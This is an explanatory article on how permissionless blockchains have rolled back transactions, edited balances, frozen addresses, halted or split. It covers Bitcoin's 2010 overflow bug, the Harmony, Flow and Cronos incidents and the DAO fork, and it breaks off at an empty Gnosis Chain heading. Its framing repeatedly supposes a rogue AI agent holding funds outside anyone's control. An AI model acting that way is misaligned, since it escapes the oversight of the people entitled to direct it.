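# Emergency forks, freezes and halts against particular actors on permissionless blockchains

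## How a blockchain agrees on its history, and who can change it

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers store in identical copies and extend together, usually without a central owner. Anyone may use a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, and in principle help run it, without asking for approval. The operators of these networks have at times reversed transactions, frozen addresses, stopped a whole chain or split away from it to deal with one party, although people often call the networks immutable, meaning that nobody can alter the record once it is written. These cases raise the question of who has the power to act against a single user, and whether they would use it against a rogue AI agent.

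From here on, "rogue AI agent" means an AI system that acts and holds resources outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. A trading program that steals on its owner's orders does not count, because the owner still directs it and the authorities can look for the owner.

Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) write in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that calling blockchains immutable is "not strictly true". They prefer "tamper evident and tamper resistant". Mathematics makes tampering evident, but resistance to it depends largely on what a group of people will agree to do.

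### Blocks, keys and nodes

A block is a batch of transactions. Each block contains a short fingerprint, called a hash, computed from the data in the previous block. Changing an old transaction therefore breaks every later link in the chain, and anyone with a copy can see the change.

A user holds a private key, which is a secret number. Software uses this key to derive a public key and an address, the string of characters to which other people send funds. To spend, the user signs a transaction with the private key, and the network checks that the signature matches and that the balance is large enough. The network does not check who the sender is, so it treats an individual, a bank and a computer program the same way.

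Signatures also limit what the operators can do. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a page of Ethereum's public documentation, explains that a successful attacker cannot create new ether (Ethereum's currency) or drain other people's accounts, contrary to common belief. Under the existing rules, even a large majority of operators can only block someone's payments or undo recent ones. They would need different software to move coins against the holder's will.

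The computers that run this software are called nodes. A full node keeps the whole chain and checks each new block against the rules. Some node operators also produce blocks. They are called miners on a proof-of-work chain and validators on a proof-of-stake chain.

### Counting work and counting stake

Two miners sometimes produce a block at nearly the same moment, and one block may contain a payment that the other lacks. Nodes then need a rule for choosing between them. Bitcoin's rule counts computational work rather than nodes, because one person can start a thousand nodes. To produce a block, a miner must find a hash of the block's header that falls below a set limit, which takes trial and error. The software resets the limit every 2,016 blocks so that the next 2,016 take about two weeks, or ten minutes each.

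Nodes follow the valid chain that would take the most work to recreate. *Block Chain*, a chapter of Bitcoin's developer documentation, explains that anyone who wants to alter an old block must therefore redo the work on it and every later block, while honest miners keep adding new ones. A group with more than half the computing power can do this reliably, and a smaller group still has a good chance of succeeding. A payment becomes safer with each block added after it, but the rules never forbid reversing it.

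Proof of stake replaces computing power with deposits. Validators lock up tokens, or receive them by delegation from other holders, and this stake sets the weight of their votes. Many such chains treat a block as final once validators with more than two thirds of the stake have voted for it, which means the protocol's own rules no longer allow anyone to replace it.

The two-thirds threshold means that two conflicting blocks can both be approved only if validators holding at least a third of the stake vote for both. Suppose 100 validators have equal stake, so a block needs 67 votes. Two rival blocks at the same height would need 134 votes between them, so at least 34 validators would have to vote for both, and their signatures would prove it. Ethereum penalizes this by destroying the misbehaving validators' stake, which is called slashing. If two conflicting histories ever become final, the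 protocol burns at least a third of all staked ether, according to eth2book.info's *Technical Overview*, part of an online handbook on Ethereum's design.

The same arithmetic lets a minority stop a chain that waits for the vote before moving on. At least 34 of the 100 must go silent, which leaves 66, one vote short.

A single validator can omit a payment from the blocks it proposes, but the next proposer will include it. A group of 34 can keep the payment out by refusing to vote for any block that contains it, since such a block cannot reach 67 votes. Blocks without the payment still pass as usual. *The Sum of Its Parts* (2020), an analysis of networks whose nodes each choose whom to rely on, describes the general case, in which a group with a member in every possible quorum can stop the network entirely or censor it by blocking selectively. The other 66 validators could put pressure on the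 censors by continuing to propose the payment, though each attempt would waste a turn. If 67 validators were censoring, the remaining 33 would have no such leverage, because the 67 could approve blocks without them.

*Incentives Against Power Grabs* (2021) warns that such a group could use censorship to keep its position. Operators who filter transactions can also block the ones token holders would use to withdraw their delegated stake or register a rival operator.

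The counts differ for other designs. The table assumes 100 equal participants, but real stake is unequal, so the number of operators behind any of these figures can be much smaller.

| Design | To stop new blocks | To keep one transaction out | To make a block final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin (proof of work) | all 100 | 51 | never fully final |
| Typical two-thirds proof of stake | 34 | 34 | 67 |
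| Ethereum | all 100 (34 stop finality only) | 51 | 67 |
| Solana since October 2026 | 41 | 41 | 80 in one round, or 60 in two |

The Solana row reflects a protocol change on 21 October 2026, which Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026) documents. Before the change, a block needed votes from more than two thirds of validators. With a threshold of 60 of 100, two rival blocks can both succeed only if at least 20 validators vote for both. The lower threshold lets the network tolerate more absent validators but fewer that vote twice.

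Ethereum differs because it divides the job between two protocols. One, as eth2book.info explains, keeps blocks coming by following the branch with the most vote weight. The other makes blocks final by a two-thirds vote. If 40 of the 100 validators go offline, the other 60 keep producing blocks and people keep making payments, but no new blocks become final. A mechanism called the "inactivity leak" then shrinks the absent validators' stake until those present hold two thirds of the total again. In this example, the absent stake has to fall from 40 units to 30.

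This happened on a small scale in May 2023, when Ethereum twice lost finality because two validator programs used too much computing power on mostly worthless votes. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* reported that participation fell to 30.7 per cent in one epoch, a voting period of about six minutes, and that users largely did not notice. The research firm Delphi Digital judged in *Ethereum goes 30 mins without finalization* that Solana or a Cosmos chain would have gone offline. Halting the chain is therefore an unpromising way to stop a thief on Ethereum.

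The time to finality sets how long a majority can replace a block by ordinary means before it must override the rules. Edgington, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, puts Ethereum's time to finality at over 13 minutes. Solana's fell from 12.8 seconds to a target of about 150 milliseconds with the change of protocol, which is too short for people to confer.

To restart a stopped two-thirds chain, at least 67 of the 100 validators must return at the same block with compatible software, and operators may require more. *Restarting a Solana Cluster*, instructions from Anza, the company behind Solana's main validator software, predates the new protocol and tells operators to wait until 80 per cent of the stake is online. Helius, a Solana infrastructure company, says the extra stake allows for some nodes failing again immediately. If 80 validators return, 13 can drop out and still leave the necessary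 67. If too few return, the participants agree on a list of missing validators, and the next restart attempt deactivates all the stake behind them. Their delegators then have to delegate again. Participants make these decisions without an on-chain vote because the chain is not running.

### Changing the rules

All these thresholds assume that the rules stay fixed. They are rules in software, though, and people can write new software.

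Todd's *Soft forks are safer than hard forks* defines a soft fork as a change that makes previously valid blocks invalid, and a hard fork as one that makes previously invalid blocks valid. In an example from Yaga and colleagues, a network cuts its maximum block size from 1 megabyte to half a megabyte. This is a soft fork because old nodes still accept the smaller blocks. Raising the maximum would be a hard fork because old nodes would reject the larger blocks, and every operator would have to upgrade or remain behind on another chain.

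A rule that no block may contain a payment from a certain address is a soft fork. Old nodes accept blocks that lack the payment, and if most of the mining power enforces the rule, the resulting chain has the most work, so old nodes follow it too. A rule that moves the coins at that address without the owner's signature is a hard fork, because old nodes reject the move as invalid. This is largely why blocking somebody's funds needs less cooperation than taking them.

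Developers write the software releases, which gives them a power that voting thresholds don't reflect. In 2013 a faulty new version of Bitcoin's most popular software created two competing chains. Yaga and colleagues recount that the developers chose to return to the old version, which determined which chain would survive. Solana's change of protocol was a milder case. Validators who ran either of two other programs, Firedancer and Frankendancer, had to switch to one built on Anza's code to keep voting. But developers cannot install software on other people's machines. Bitcoin's later soft forks typically took effect only after miners with 75 or 95 per cent of the computing power had signalled that they were ready, while others took effect on a preset date and relied on users' nodes to enforce them.

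If some miners or validators refuse the change, the network may split in two, and the outcome then depends on businesses that need not run a validator. Every holder now has coins on both chains. Exchanges decide which coin keeps the old ticker symbol, and most customers will assume that one is the original. Whether miners or validators can sell their rewards at a decent price depends on the same decision. Issuers of dollar stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar each, have less freedom and perhaps more influence. A split copies the tokens but not the dollars backing them, so the company can honour only one set, and every loan or trade that relies on the tokens on the other chain is at risk.

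Ethereum's documentation describes these outsiders as a defence against an attacker who controls most of the stake. The community could adopt a minority chain, expel the attacker's validators and burn their deposits. Even expulsion alone would buy time, because enough new validators to double the staked ether would need about 200 days to enter. *Frequently Asked Questions*, on the same site, notes that exchanges and applications would also have to recognise the new chain, and it lists censorship among the attacks that might call for such a response. By this account, a majority of validators that froze an address against the community's wishes could end up on the abandoned chain. But *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* says the switch would be a substantial governance challenge. Honest users would lose from it, and others who had gained from the attack might resist it.

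### Five kinds of intervention

The measures that networks have taken fall into five kinds:

- A rollback replaces confirmed blocks with a different history and so discards the transactions in them.
- A ledger edit writes a change of balances or contract code into the software at a chosen block and leaves earlier history in place.
- An address freeze is a refusal by block producers, or by a body with emergency powers, to let a named address transact.
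- A halt stops block production for everyone, by failure or by decision.
- A chain split divides a network lastingly into two that share a past and follow different rules or balances.

A halt can allow time for a ledger edit, and an edit that part of the community rejects can split the chain. Companies that issue tokens have a separate tool, the issuer freeze, which blocks an address from moving one particular token and leaves the chain itself unchanged.

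In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) classify emergency measures by how much they affect and by who can trigger them. A measure may affect anything from a single account to the entire network. It can be triggered by a few key holders, by a delegated body such as a security council (a small group with keys that can change a network's contracts in an emergency), or by a vote or broad informal agreement. They argue that narrow measures spare bystanders but require better evidence about whom to target, and that a small group acts faster but is more open to accusations of arbitrary power.

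People tend to argue about whether a measure repairs a general fault or targets a particular party, a distinction that neither scheme quite captures. In 2010, Bitcoin's developers undid the effects of a bug that had created coins out of nothing, and the repair would have been the same whoever had received them. Ethereum's 2016 fork moved the funds that one attacker had taken from The DAO, an investment contract. A rough test is whether the change contains an address. Measures that include one put at risk what Ethereum's community calls credible neutrality, which means that a network's rules can be seen not to favour or target any particular person.

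Some cases are hard to classify by this test. A halt names nobody, even when the operators call it to trap one thief. Solana's restart list names particular validators, but only for being absent. Ethereum's documentation says the response to an attack on consensus should target the attacker as narrowly as possible, so naming a party is desirable in that case. An AI agent that signs its payments correctly is not hard to classify in this way. It has broken no rule of the chain and there is no fault to repair, so anyone who wanted to act against it on the chain would have to name its addresses or stop everybody.

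## Rollbacks: discarding confirmed transactions

To roll back a chain, operators pick a block from before the trouble, treat it as the latest one and build a new history on top of it. This removes every later transaction from the record, regardless of who sent it. A removed transaction takes effect again only if someone resubmits it and it is still valid.

Proof-of-work chains also drop recent blocks by chance, in what is called a reorganisation, or reorg. U.Today's *Bitcoin Network Experiences Rare Two-Block Reorg, What Does It Mean?* describes one from March 2026. Two mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power) found one block each on the same branch, while a third pool, Foundry USA, found two rival blocks at the same heights. Foundry then found the next three blocks, so nodes switched to its branch and dropped the other two pools' blocks. Nobody had objected to anything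 in them, and miners could include any missing payments in later blocks.

A deliberate rollback on Bitcoin uses the same mechanism. People change which blocks their software accepts, and the new branch replaces the old one once it contains more work. On a chain with finality, the operators have to agree to load a different copy of the ledger.

### Bitcoin's overflow bug

On 15 August 2010 someone sent a transaction that spent half a bitcoin and paid out more than 184 billion, about 8,800 times the number of bitcoins that should ever exist. A miner included it in block 74,638, and every node accepted the block.

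The cause was the way the software added numbers. It counted in satoshis, of which there are 100 million to a bitcoin, and held the sum in a signed 64-bit integer. The largest value that fits is one less than 2⁶³, or about 9.2 quintillion. A sum slightly above that limit wraps round to a negative number, which equals the true sum minus 2⁶⁴. Learn Bitcoin's *The Inflation Bug Postmortem* gives each of the transaction's two outputs as 92,233,720,368.54275808 BTC, which is 500,000 satoshis less than 2⁶³. Each fitted, but their sum did not:

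| | Satoshis |
|---|---|
| The two outputs added together | 18,446,744,073,708,551,616 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 |
| The sum after wrapping round | −1,000,000 |

The software checked that no single output was negative and that the transaction did not pay out more than it took in. The computed total of the outputs was minus a million satoshis (−0.01 BTC), which is less than the 0.5 BTC input, so the transaction passed. The miner collected the apparent difference of 0.51 BTC as a fee. Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident* gives a slightly higher total for the coins created, 184,467,440,737.09551616 BTC, because it includes the 0.01 BTC by which the fee exceeded the input.

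Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) argues convincingly that the transaction was deliberate, since no wallet held anything near such amounts and someone must have built it by hand. The sender's identity and motive remain unknown.

The block was timestamped 17:05 UTC. At 18:08 Jeff Garzik, a developer, asked about the "strange block" on the Bitcoin forum. In another thread, *overflow bug SERIOUS*, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, asked people to stop mining, because a replacement branch would catch up faster if fewer people extended the bad one. Satoshi committed a fix to the source code at 21:35 and announced the new version, 0.3.10, at 23:48. Someone mined the first block of the repaired branch five minutes later. At 08:20 the next day, about 15 hours after the bad block, the repaired branch overtook the bad one at block 74,691. In a post shortly afterwards,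 Satoshi estimated that this had happened "somewhere around 74689". By Learn Bitcoin's count, the network discarded 53 blocks.

The fix rejected any transaction whose outputs, individually or in total, exceeded 21 million BTC. It was a soft fork, so nodes running the old software switched to the repaired branch on their own once it was longer. Satoshi warned that miners running the old software had to upgrade because they were still trying to put the overflow transaction into every block they made.

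The fix did not target a specific address, and the sender got the original half bitcoin back because the payment that spent it had been discarded. According to Bitcoin Wiki, that half bitcoin appears to have come from a faucet, a site that gave away small amounts, and nobody has spent it since. The block at height 74,638 is now an ordinary one with three transactions and a 50 BTC reward.

Few people had to agree to the rollback. According to Learn Bitcoin, the network had a few hundred users and a couple of thousand nodes. Satoshi wrote the patch, and Gavin Andresen, another developer, tested his own in parallel. Satoshi told users to replace their block files with a copy from a forum member called knightmb, or to delete the files and download everything again, which would put a heavy load on the network. Two or three hours after the release, Satoshi reported that more than half of the nodes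 he was connected to already ran the new version, and guessed that they had more computing power than the nodes on the bad chain.

Bitcoin Institute concludes that centralised decision-making saved a decentralised system, and that people adopted the patch on trust. Learn Bitcoin replies that nobody could force operators to install it. Both descriptions fit the events. Operators could have refused, but they had no reason to, because a currency whose supply anyone could multiply was worthless to them. The rollback also cost them little. The miners of the 53 discarded blocks lost about 2,650 BTC in rewards, worth roughly $170 at that day's price.

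### Harmony and Ravencoin in 2026

Harmony, a small proof-of-stake network made up of two parallel chains called shards, faced a similar forgery on 11 August 2026. When a user moved Harmony's token, ONE, between shards, the first shard deducted the amount and produced a receipt, and the second credited the user and marked the receipt as used. Anmol (2026), in *Harmony $3.2M Cross-Shard Receipt Replay Exploit (Explained)*, an analysis for the security firm QuillAudits, explains that the software recognised used receipts by two fields that the validators' signatures did not cover. The attacker altered those fields in an old receipt and resubmitted it, so the second shard credited the tokens again without the first deducting anything.

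The attacker forged 3.01 trillion ONE in six transactions, about 200 times the legitimate supply. One wallet then sent 2.385 trillion of it in 477 transfers within 106 seconds. Harmony's developers released a patch the next morning that prevented further forgeries but left the forged ONE in circulation.

Harmony considered burning the forged tokens, blacklisting wallets, issuing a new token and selectively restoring legitimate transactions after a rollback. It rejected all of these on 17 August in favour of one cut-off for everyone, which it called the "fairest and most secure" option, according to The Block's *Harmony plans pre-attack rollback after exploiter forged 3 trillion ONE tokens* (2026). The forged tokens had passed through trading pools and bridges and mixed with other people's holdings. Crowdfund Insider reported that the team worried targeted measures could harm innocent users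 or leave inconsistencies that would invite another attack.

Selective restoration is difficult. Someone who bought ONE from an automated trading pool after the attack got a price that depended on the forged tokens already sold into it. If the team removed those sales and replayed the purchase, the buyer would receive a different amount, and might not have bought at that price. Every later trade in the pool would change too. The team would have had to decide case by case which results to honour.

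The cut-off discarded 109,126 regular transactions and 315 staking transactions. Castro (2026), in *Harmony Proposes Rollback To Resolve Hack That Forged Trillions of Tokens*, reported Harmony's estimate that 96 per cent of the affected transactions were automated, with trading bots responsible for 99,863. That made the decision easier, because a rollback would have angered many more users on a chain where people paid wages and rent.

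Validators had already approved the discarded blocks by the usual vote of more than two thirds. Simply rewinding their databases would have left behind some data from the discarded period, which might have reopened the attack or left validators on different versions of the chain. The team instead prepared replacement databases that ended at 23:25:37 UTC on 11 August, and validators loaded them. Both shards went back to that moment because they had to stay synchronized, although the forgery had affected only one. According to Anmol, enough validators returned to restart both shards, and a day later Harmony declared the rollback complete.

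A rollback does not reverse trades recorded only in an exchange's own books. When an exchange receives a deposit, it credits the customer in those books, and the customer can sell at once. If a rollback erases the deposit, the exchange still owes ONE to whoever bought it but no longer has the tokens. The Defiant's *Harmony Proposes Sunsetting Network and Moving ONE to Ethereum* reported that in September Harmony was still working through a gap of 6.581 billion ONE with six exchanges. That is more than two fifths of the legitimate supply before the attack. Harmony had cut the figure from about 10.2 billion by matching transfers between exchanges, but it stressed that this did not mean it had recovered any funds. The security firm Verichains found no verified figure for what the attacker had made.

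On 6 September Harmony said it planned to shut the network down, move ONE to Ethereum and go into AI video. The Block's *Harmony to fully sunset Layer 1, proposes token migration to Ethereum* (2026) quoted its reason: "the threats posed by state actors and AI agents are too great". Validators could stop their nodes from 10 September, although the notice called the plan non-binding. The rollback had repaired the ledger, but the team still did not think the chain was worth defending. It would be unfair to blame the rollback for the shutdown, since The Defiant put the chain's fees at $2.35 for one day and the token had lost more than 99 per cent of its value since 2021.

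Ravencoin, a proof-of-work chain based on Bitcoin's code, was also rolled back that month. Attackers had used a bug to mine invalid blocks, and although the developers patched it, the chain contained roughly four days of invalid history. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Ravencoin rolls back blockchain after exploit* reported that two pools largely controlled the mining and had already begun to roll the chain back. Several exchanges stopped deposits and withdrawals of the coin as a precaution. The technical case for a rollback resembled Bitcoin's, since the blocks broke the intended rules regardless of who made them. But the invalid history lasted more than six times as long as Bitcoin's bad chain, and Ravencoin's users could trade the coin on exchanges during that time.

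### Flow and the trouble with bridges

Flow, a blockchain originally built for games and digital collectibles, planned a rollback in December 2025 after an attacker took about $3.9 million. The rollback would have returned the chain to its state before the exploit. The companies that ran bridges to other networks objected, and Flow dropped the plan.

A bridge lets people use tokens from one chain on another. It typically locks the tokens on the first chain and releases an equal amount on the second. Each side relies on the other's record, and a rollback changes only one of them. Suppose Alice moves 100 tokens from Flow to Ethereum and Bob moves 100 the other way, both during the period that Flow later discards:

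| | Before the transfer | After the transfer | After Flow rolls back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 100 on Flow | 100 on Ethereum | 100 on each chain |
| Bob | 100 on Ethereum | 100 on Flow | nothing on either |

Alice now has twice what she started with. The tokens she locked on Flow are back in her account, so nothing backs the ones she holds on Ethereum, and the bridge or its other customers must bear the loss. Bob's tokens remain locked on Ethereum, but Flow has no record that he received their equivalent. The bridge operator could compensate him manually, if it still has the money after covering the loss from Alice's tokens.

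Developers and infrastructure companies warned that the rollback could force bridges and exchanges to spend days reconciling their records, according to an article that the crypto exchange MEXC republished. They also warned of replays. A transaction from the discarded period still carries a valid signature, so anyone with a copy may be able to submit it again on the rewound chain, even if the sender no longer wants the payment to go through. *Flow scraps blockchain 'rollback' plan after community backlash over decentralization* reported that Alex Smirnov, co-founder of deBridge, one of Flow's main bridge providers, complained that his company had received "zero communication or coordination" before the plan. This was a serious omission because the bridges' records would no longer match the rewound chain.

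Flow then switched to a recovery limited to accounts it had linked to the exploit. Everyone else's transactions stayed in place, so transfers like Alice's and Bob's still matched on both chains, but somebody had to decide which accounts belonged on the list. Harmony had considered much the same choice and chosen a rollback. Forged tokens were scattered through its pools, and it had few users who could object to losing a week of history.

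*Rollback-Free Cross-Chain Atomicity Through Forward-Only Correction* (Hossain, Bappy and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in applications that span several chains. An operation should happen on every chain involved or on none, which is difficult when one chain has already confirmed its part. As the title suggests, the proposed approach is to make a further correction rather than a reversal. Flow's second plan similarly dealt with the damage in new blocks and left the old ones alone.

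The damage from a rollback therefore depends on how many outside parties have acted on the discarded blocks. Bitcoin had no bridges and hardly any exchanges at the time of its August 2010 rollback. On a busy chain today, a few hours of history may include loans against bridged tokens, redemptions of stablecoins for dollars and payments for goods that have already shipped. Ethereum developers cited such dependencies as a reason to reject calls for a rollback after the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. Operators cannot solve the problem by acting faster, because a bridge transfer may take only minutes.

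### Rollbacks against a single thief

A rollback can take money from one thief, as happened on Cronos, a chain launched by the exchange Crypto.com. White's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* describes how an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token and borrowed more than $75 million against it from Tectonic, a lending platform. The operators stopped the chain for almost 24 hours and restored it to a block before the attack. The attacker had already moved about $6 million to Ethereum, but lost the rest, more than nine tenths of the borrowed money, in the rollback.

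Cronos was easier to stop than larger networks because it had relatively few validators and Crypto.com controlled many of them. Critics still objected to an interruption of nearly a day over a fault in somebody else's application. The rollback discarded everyone's transactions after the chosen block, including the thief's. At Harmony, the operators discarded more than 109,000 transactions to remove six.

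The thief also keeps the private keys and can use them on the restored chain. If a bug made the theft possible, a patch prevents a repeat. Without one, the same transaction can quickly return, as it did on Bitcoin when miners were still running the old software. A patch to the chain can't prevent thefts that rely on a stolen password or a fraudulent investment scheme. Harmony did name its attacker's addresses, but in a list of four wallets that it sent to exchanges with a request to freeze the funds. It sent the list a few hours after the attack, five days before it announced the rollback.

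A rollback also needs a point to return to. Harmony could choose one to the second, because the first forged tokens appeared at a known time and nearly everything before then was beyond dispute. There is no such point when a person or an AI agent has built up a fortune through months of ordinary payments. To undo those payments, the operators would have to discard months of everyone's transactions, and the same party could start again the next day.

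## Changing balances by decree: the DAO fork and its successors

A ledger edit changes balances through the software itself, so it can take money from an address without discarding anyone's transactions. Ethereum's developers call this an irregular state change.

Suppose a thief takes 50 coins from Alice in block 100, and Carol pays Dan 5 coins in block 110. If, at block 200, the operators roll the chain back to block 99, Alice has her coins again, but Carol's payment to Dan disappears along with every other payment made since block 99. If they instead edit the ledger to move 50 coins from the thief's address to Alice's, Dan keeps his 5 and the theft stays on record in block 100.

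An edit can reverse the theft without harming anyone else only while the thief still has the coins. If he has sold them to Erin, the operators must either take them from her, though she paid for them, or create 50 new coins, which dilutes every other holder's share.

The best-known ledger edit is Ethereum's DAO fork of July 2016. It took effect 33 days after the theft and kept every transaction from those days, so it was not a rollback, although people often call it one.

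### The DAO and the flaw in its code

The DAO was an investment fund built as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to its code. People sent it ether in return for tokens, which they could use to vote on which projects to finance. In three weeks it raised 11.5 million ether, then worth about $150 million. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016), published 22 days before the theft, put this at 16 per cent of all the ether in existence. The paper warned that the voting rules gave investors reasons to vote strategically, but the thief used a different weakness, in the code for leaving the fund.

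An investor who wanted to leave could split off into a new fund, known as a child DAO, which ran the same code. To carry out a split, the contract moved the investor's share of the ether into the child DAO, paid the investor any reward due, and then set the investor's token balance to zero.

The second step was dangerous because a payment to a contract on Ethereum can trigger that contract's code. The attacker collected the reward through a contract that responded by requesting the split again. The DAO had not yet reached its third step, so its records still showed the attacker's full balance, and it moved the same share a second time.

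Suppose the fund holds 1,000 ether and the attacker's tokens are worth 10:

| | Attacker's recorded share | Ether in The DAO | Ether in the child DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| First request moves the share | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| Second request, before the first has finished | 10 | 980 | 20 |
| Third request, before the second has finished | 10 | 970 | 30 |
| All three requests finish | 0 | 970 | 30 |

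Programmers call this a re-entrancy flaw because the attacker re-enters the function while it is still running. If the contract had set the balance to zero before paying out, the second request would have withdrawn nothing.

Technical limits allowed the attacker only about 30 nested requests in one transaction, after which The DAO would have wiped the attacker's tokens. The attacker's code therefore moved the tokens to a second account just before the requests finished, so The DAO zeroed an empty account. The second account then sent the tokens back for the next round.

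Several programmers had already found the problem with these repeated calls. According to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*, a possible fix was available on 14 June, but the developers had not put it in place when the attack began on 17 June.

The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million and nearly a third of the fund, into a child DAO nicknamed the Dark DAO. Friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move the remaining ether into a "Whitehat DAO" before anyone else could steal it. The author Laura Shin has since accused a businessman of the theft, but people could act without knowing who the attacker was because everyone could see where the ether had gone.

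On the day of the attack, Vitalik Buterin pointed out in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw any ether during a new child DAO's creation period of about 27 days. That period ran until 14 July. The Dark DAO also had the same rules as its parent, which required at least a week's debate before another split, so the community had until roughly 21 July to act.

### The soft fork and why it failed

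Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, first proposed a soft fork, which he wrote would involve "NO ROLLBACK". The new rule would invalidate any transaction that reduced the balance of The DAO or one of its child DAOs. This would keep the ether in place after the 27 days and leave time to discuss how to return it.

A week later the developers of Geth, a widely used Ethereum program, released a version that let miners vote on the freeze by changing the gas limit. Gas measures the computation that a transaction needs, and each block has a limit on its total gas, which miners can gradually raise or lower. According to *DAO Wars* (Szilágyi, 2016), miners who supported the freeze should lower the limit from 4.7 million. If it was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000, about six days later, the freeze would begin. Miners who did nothing counted as opponents.

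The freeze would also have trapped the ether of investors who had left The DAO honestly, until a later patch exempted them. A few approved accounts could have withdrawn the blocked funds and returned them to their owners.

On 28 June, two days before the soft fork was expected to start, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and Emin Gün Sirer published a serious objection to it on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016). A miner often has to run a transaction to find out whether it touches the Dark DAO, because the transaction may call a contract that calls others in turn. Normally the sender pays for this work even if the transaction fails. Under the soft fork, a transaction that touched the Dark DAO could not go into a block, so the miner would have to discard it and collect no fee.

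An attacker could exploit this with a program that computed a million hashes and called the Dark DAO on its last line. Miners would compute the hashes, reach the forbidden call and discard the transaction, so the attacker would pay nothing. Since nobody would collect the fee, the attacker could offer an enormous one, and miners would move the transaction to the front of the queue. Hess and his co-authors expected this to produce a chain of mostly empty blocks. They worried less about the thief than about people who might bet against ether and then attack the network to lower its price.

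They also considered several repairs and found none that fully worked:

- Miners could search a transaction's code for the Dark DAO's address, but a program can disguise the address and reconstruct it only while running.
- Other nodes could test transactions before passing them to miners. A program could behave innocently in the test and call the Dark DAO one block later. Every node would also need new software, which a soft fork is supposed to avoid.
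- A lower gas limit per transaction would reduce the wasted work, but it would shut out complicated contracts too.
- Miners could ban any address that had sent such a transaction. The attacker would then have to pay for new addresses, which would only make the attack a little dearer.

In *Security Alert*, an official notice from the same day, Lange (2016) confirmed the flaw and told miners they could avoid it by voting against the soft fork. No ether could leave before 14 July, so there was time to look for a better solution. Miners reversed their votes within hours, and the developers withdrew the release.

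Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) concluded from this episode that even a majority of Ethereum's miners could not shut out a chosen party, but its argument applies only to bans on what a transaction does. The post accepts that miners can still refuse transactions by sender, since they can read the sender's address before running the transaction. Filtering by sender would have helped little in 2016. The Dark DAO was a contract with no private key, so it never signed anything that miners could watch for, and the attacker could have reached it through other accounts. Coins that a thief keeps at an ordinary address are much easier to freeze.

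### The hard fork at block 1,920,000

Once the soft fork was ruled out, the community could either edit the ledger or let the attacker keep the ether. The blog Hacking Distributed estimated that without a fork, The DAO's investors would lose 30 to 100 per cent of their money, depending on what happened next. It also called a hard fork the cleanest and most secure option technically.

*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan on 15 July. The developers had drawn up a list of accounts that included The DAO, its children and some associated accounts. *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017), the formal record of the change, gives the full list of 116 addresses, including the child DAO that held the stolen ether.

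At block 1,920,000, on 20 July 2016, the software emptied all 116 accounts into a new contract called WithdrawDAO before processing any of the block's transactions. Nobody signed these transfers, and no transaction in the block records them. Investors could then give WithdrawDAO their tokens and receive 1 ether for every 100. A trustee could collect any ether the contract held beyond what investors could still claim, and was to distribute this surplus in cases that the simple rate did not cover.

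The fork left every other rule of Ethereum unchanged, which, as Detrio notes, made it unlike other hard forks. Old software still could not follow the new chain, because each Ethereum block includes a fingerprint of the state of all accounts. A node that had not moved the ether computed a different fingerprint and rejected the block. The first ten blocks on the new chain also had to carry the label "dao-hard-fork", which made it harder for an upgraded node to follow the wrong chain by accident.

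In *Hard Fork Completed*, Buterin (2016) reported that the edit had moved about 12 million ether, more than three times the amount stolen, because it also collected what the friendly hackers had rescued. Investors had already withdrawn about 4.5 million. The edit is a permanent part of Ethereum's rules because a new node that recalculates the ledger from the beginning must apply it at the right block to get the same balances as everyone else. The current specification still includes the transfer, in the Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*.

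### Who agreed to it

Wilcke wrote that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could make the decision. The developers chose Geth's default setting through a vote on Carbonvote, a website where anyone who held ether could vote by sending a transaction. Operators who upgraded without choosing a side would get the winning one, which gave the vote considerable practical force, although nobody had to accept the default.

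*Ethereum Block 1,920,000*, a note on a website for browsing the chain, says that more than 85 per cent of the votes favoured the fork. Carbonvote weighted votes by the amount of ether behind them, and the percentage excludes ether whose owners did not vote. Voters also had little time. Judging by the pace of blocks that summer, the tally took place about a day after Wilcke's post and just over four days before the fork. Investors in The DAO could vote on their own refund. The result is good evidence that the holders who took part wanted the fork, but poor evidence of what holders in general wanted.

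Todd (2016), in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, had asked for such a vote and complained of pressure on opponents. He cited a message in which Slock.it, the company behind The DAO's code, said it would be "VERY interested" to learn who was organising opposition to a hard fork.

Buterin counted roughly 85 per cent of miners on the new chain, but not all of them agreed with the fork. Once a majority seemed likely to switch, joining them was the safe business decision for everyone else. The mining pool ethpool joined even though 65 per cent of its members' vote went against the fork, because the other large pools were joining and it did not want to spend its members' computing power on a chain that would probably be abandoned.

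### Ethereum Classic

Some miners kept mining the old chain, which became known as Ethereum Classic. They refused the change to balances because the fault was in The DAO, not in the Ethereum protocol.

The edit never happened on Ethereum Classic, so the attacker kept the 3.6 million coins there. The fork took only the value of the attacker's coins on the new chain. The coins on the old chain were worth whatever people would pay for them, so the attacker would have lost everything only if that chain had died.

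The split also exposed ordinary users to replays, because a payment signed on one chain was valid on the other. Suppose Alice paid Bob 10 coins on Ethereum Classic. Bob could copy the signed payment to Ethereum and collect 10 ether there too, if Alice still had them. Buterin warned users who wanted to follow the old chain to guard against this, but told everyone else they didn't need to worry.

### Gnosis Chain, 2025

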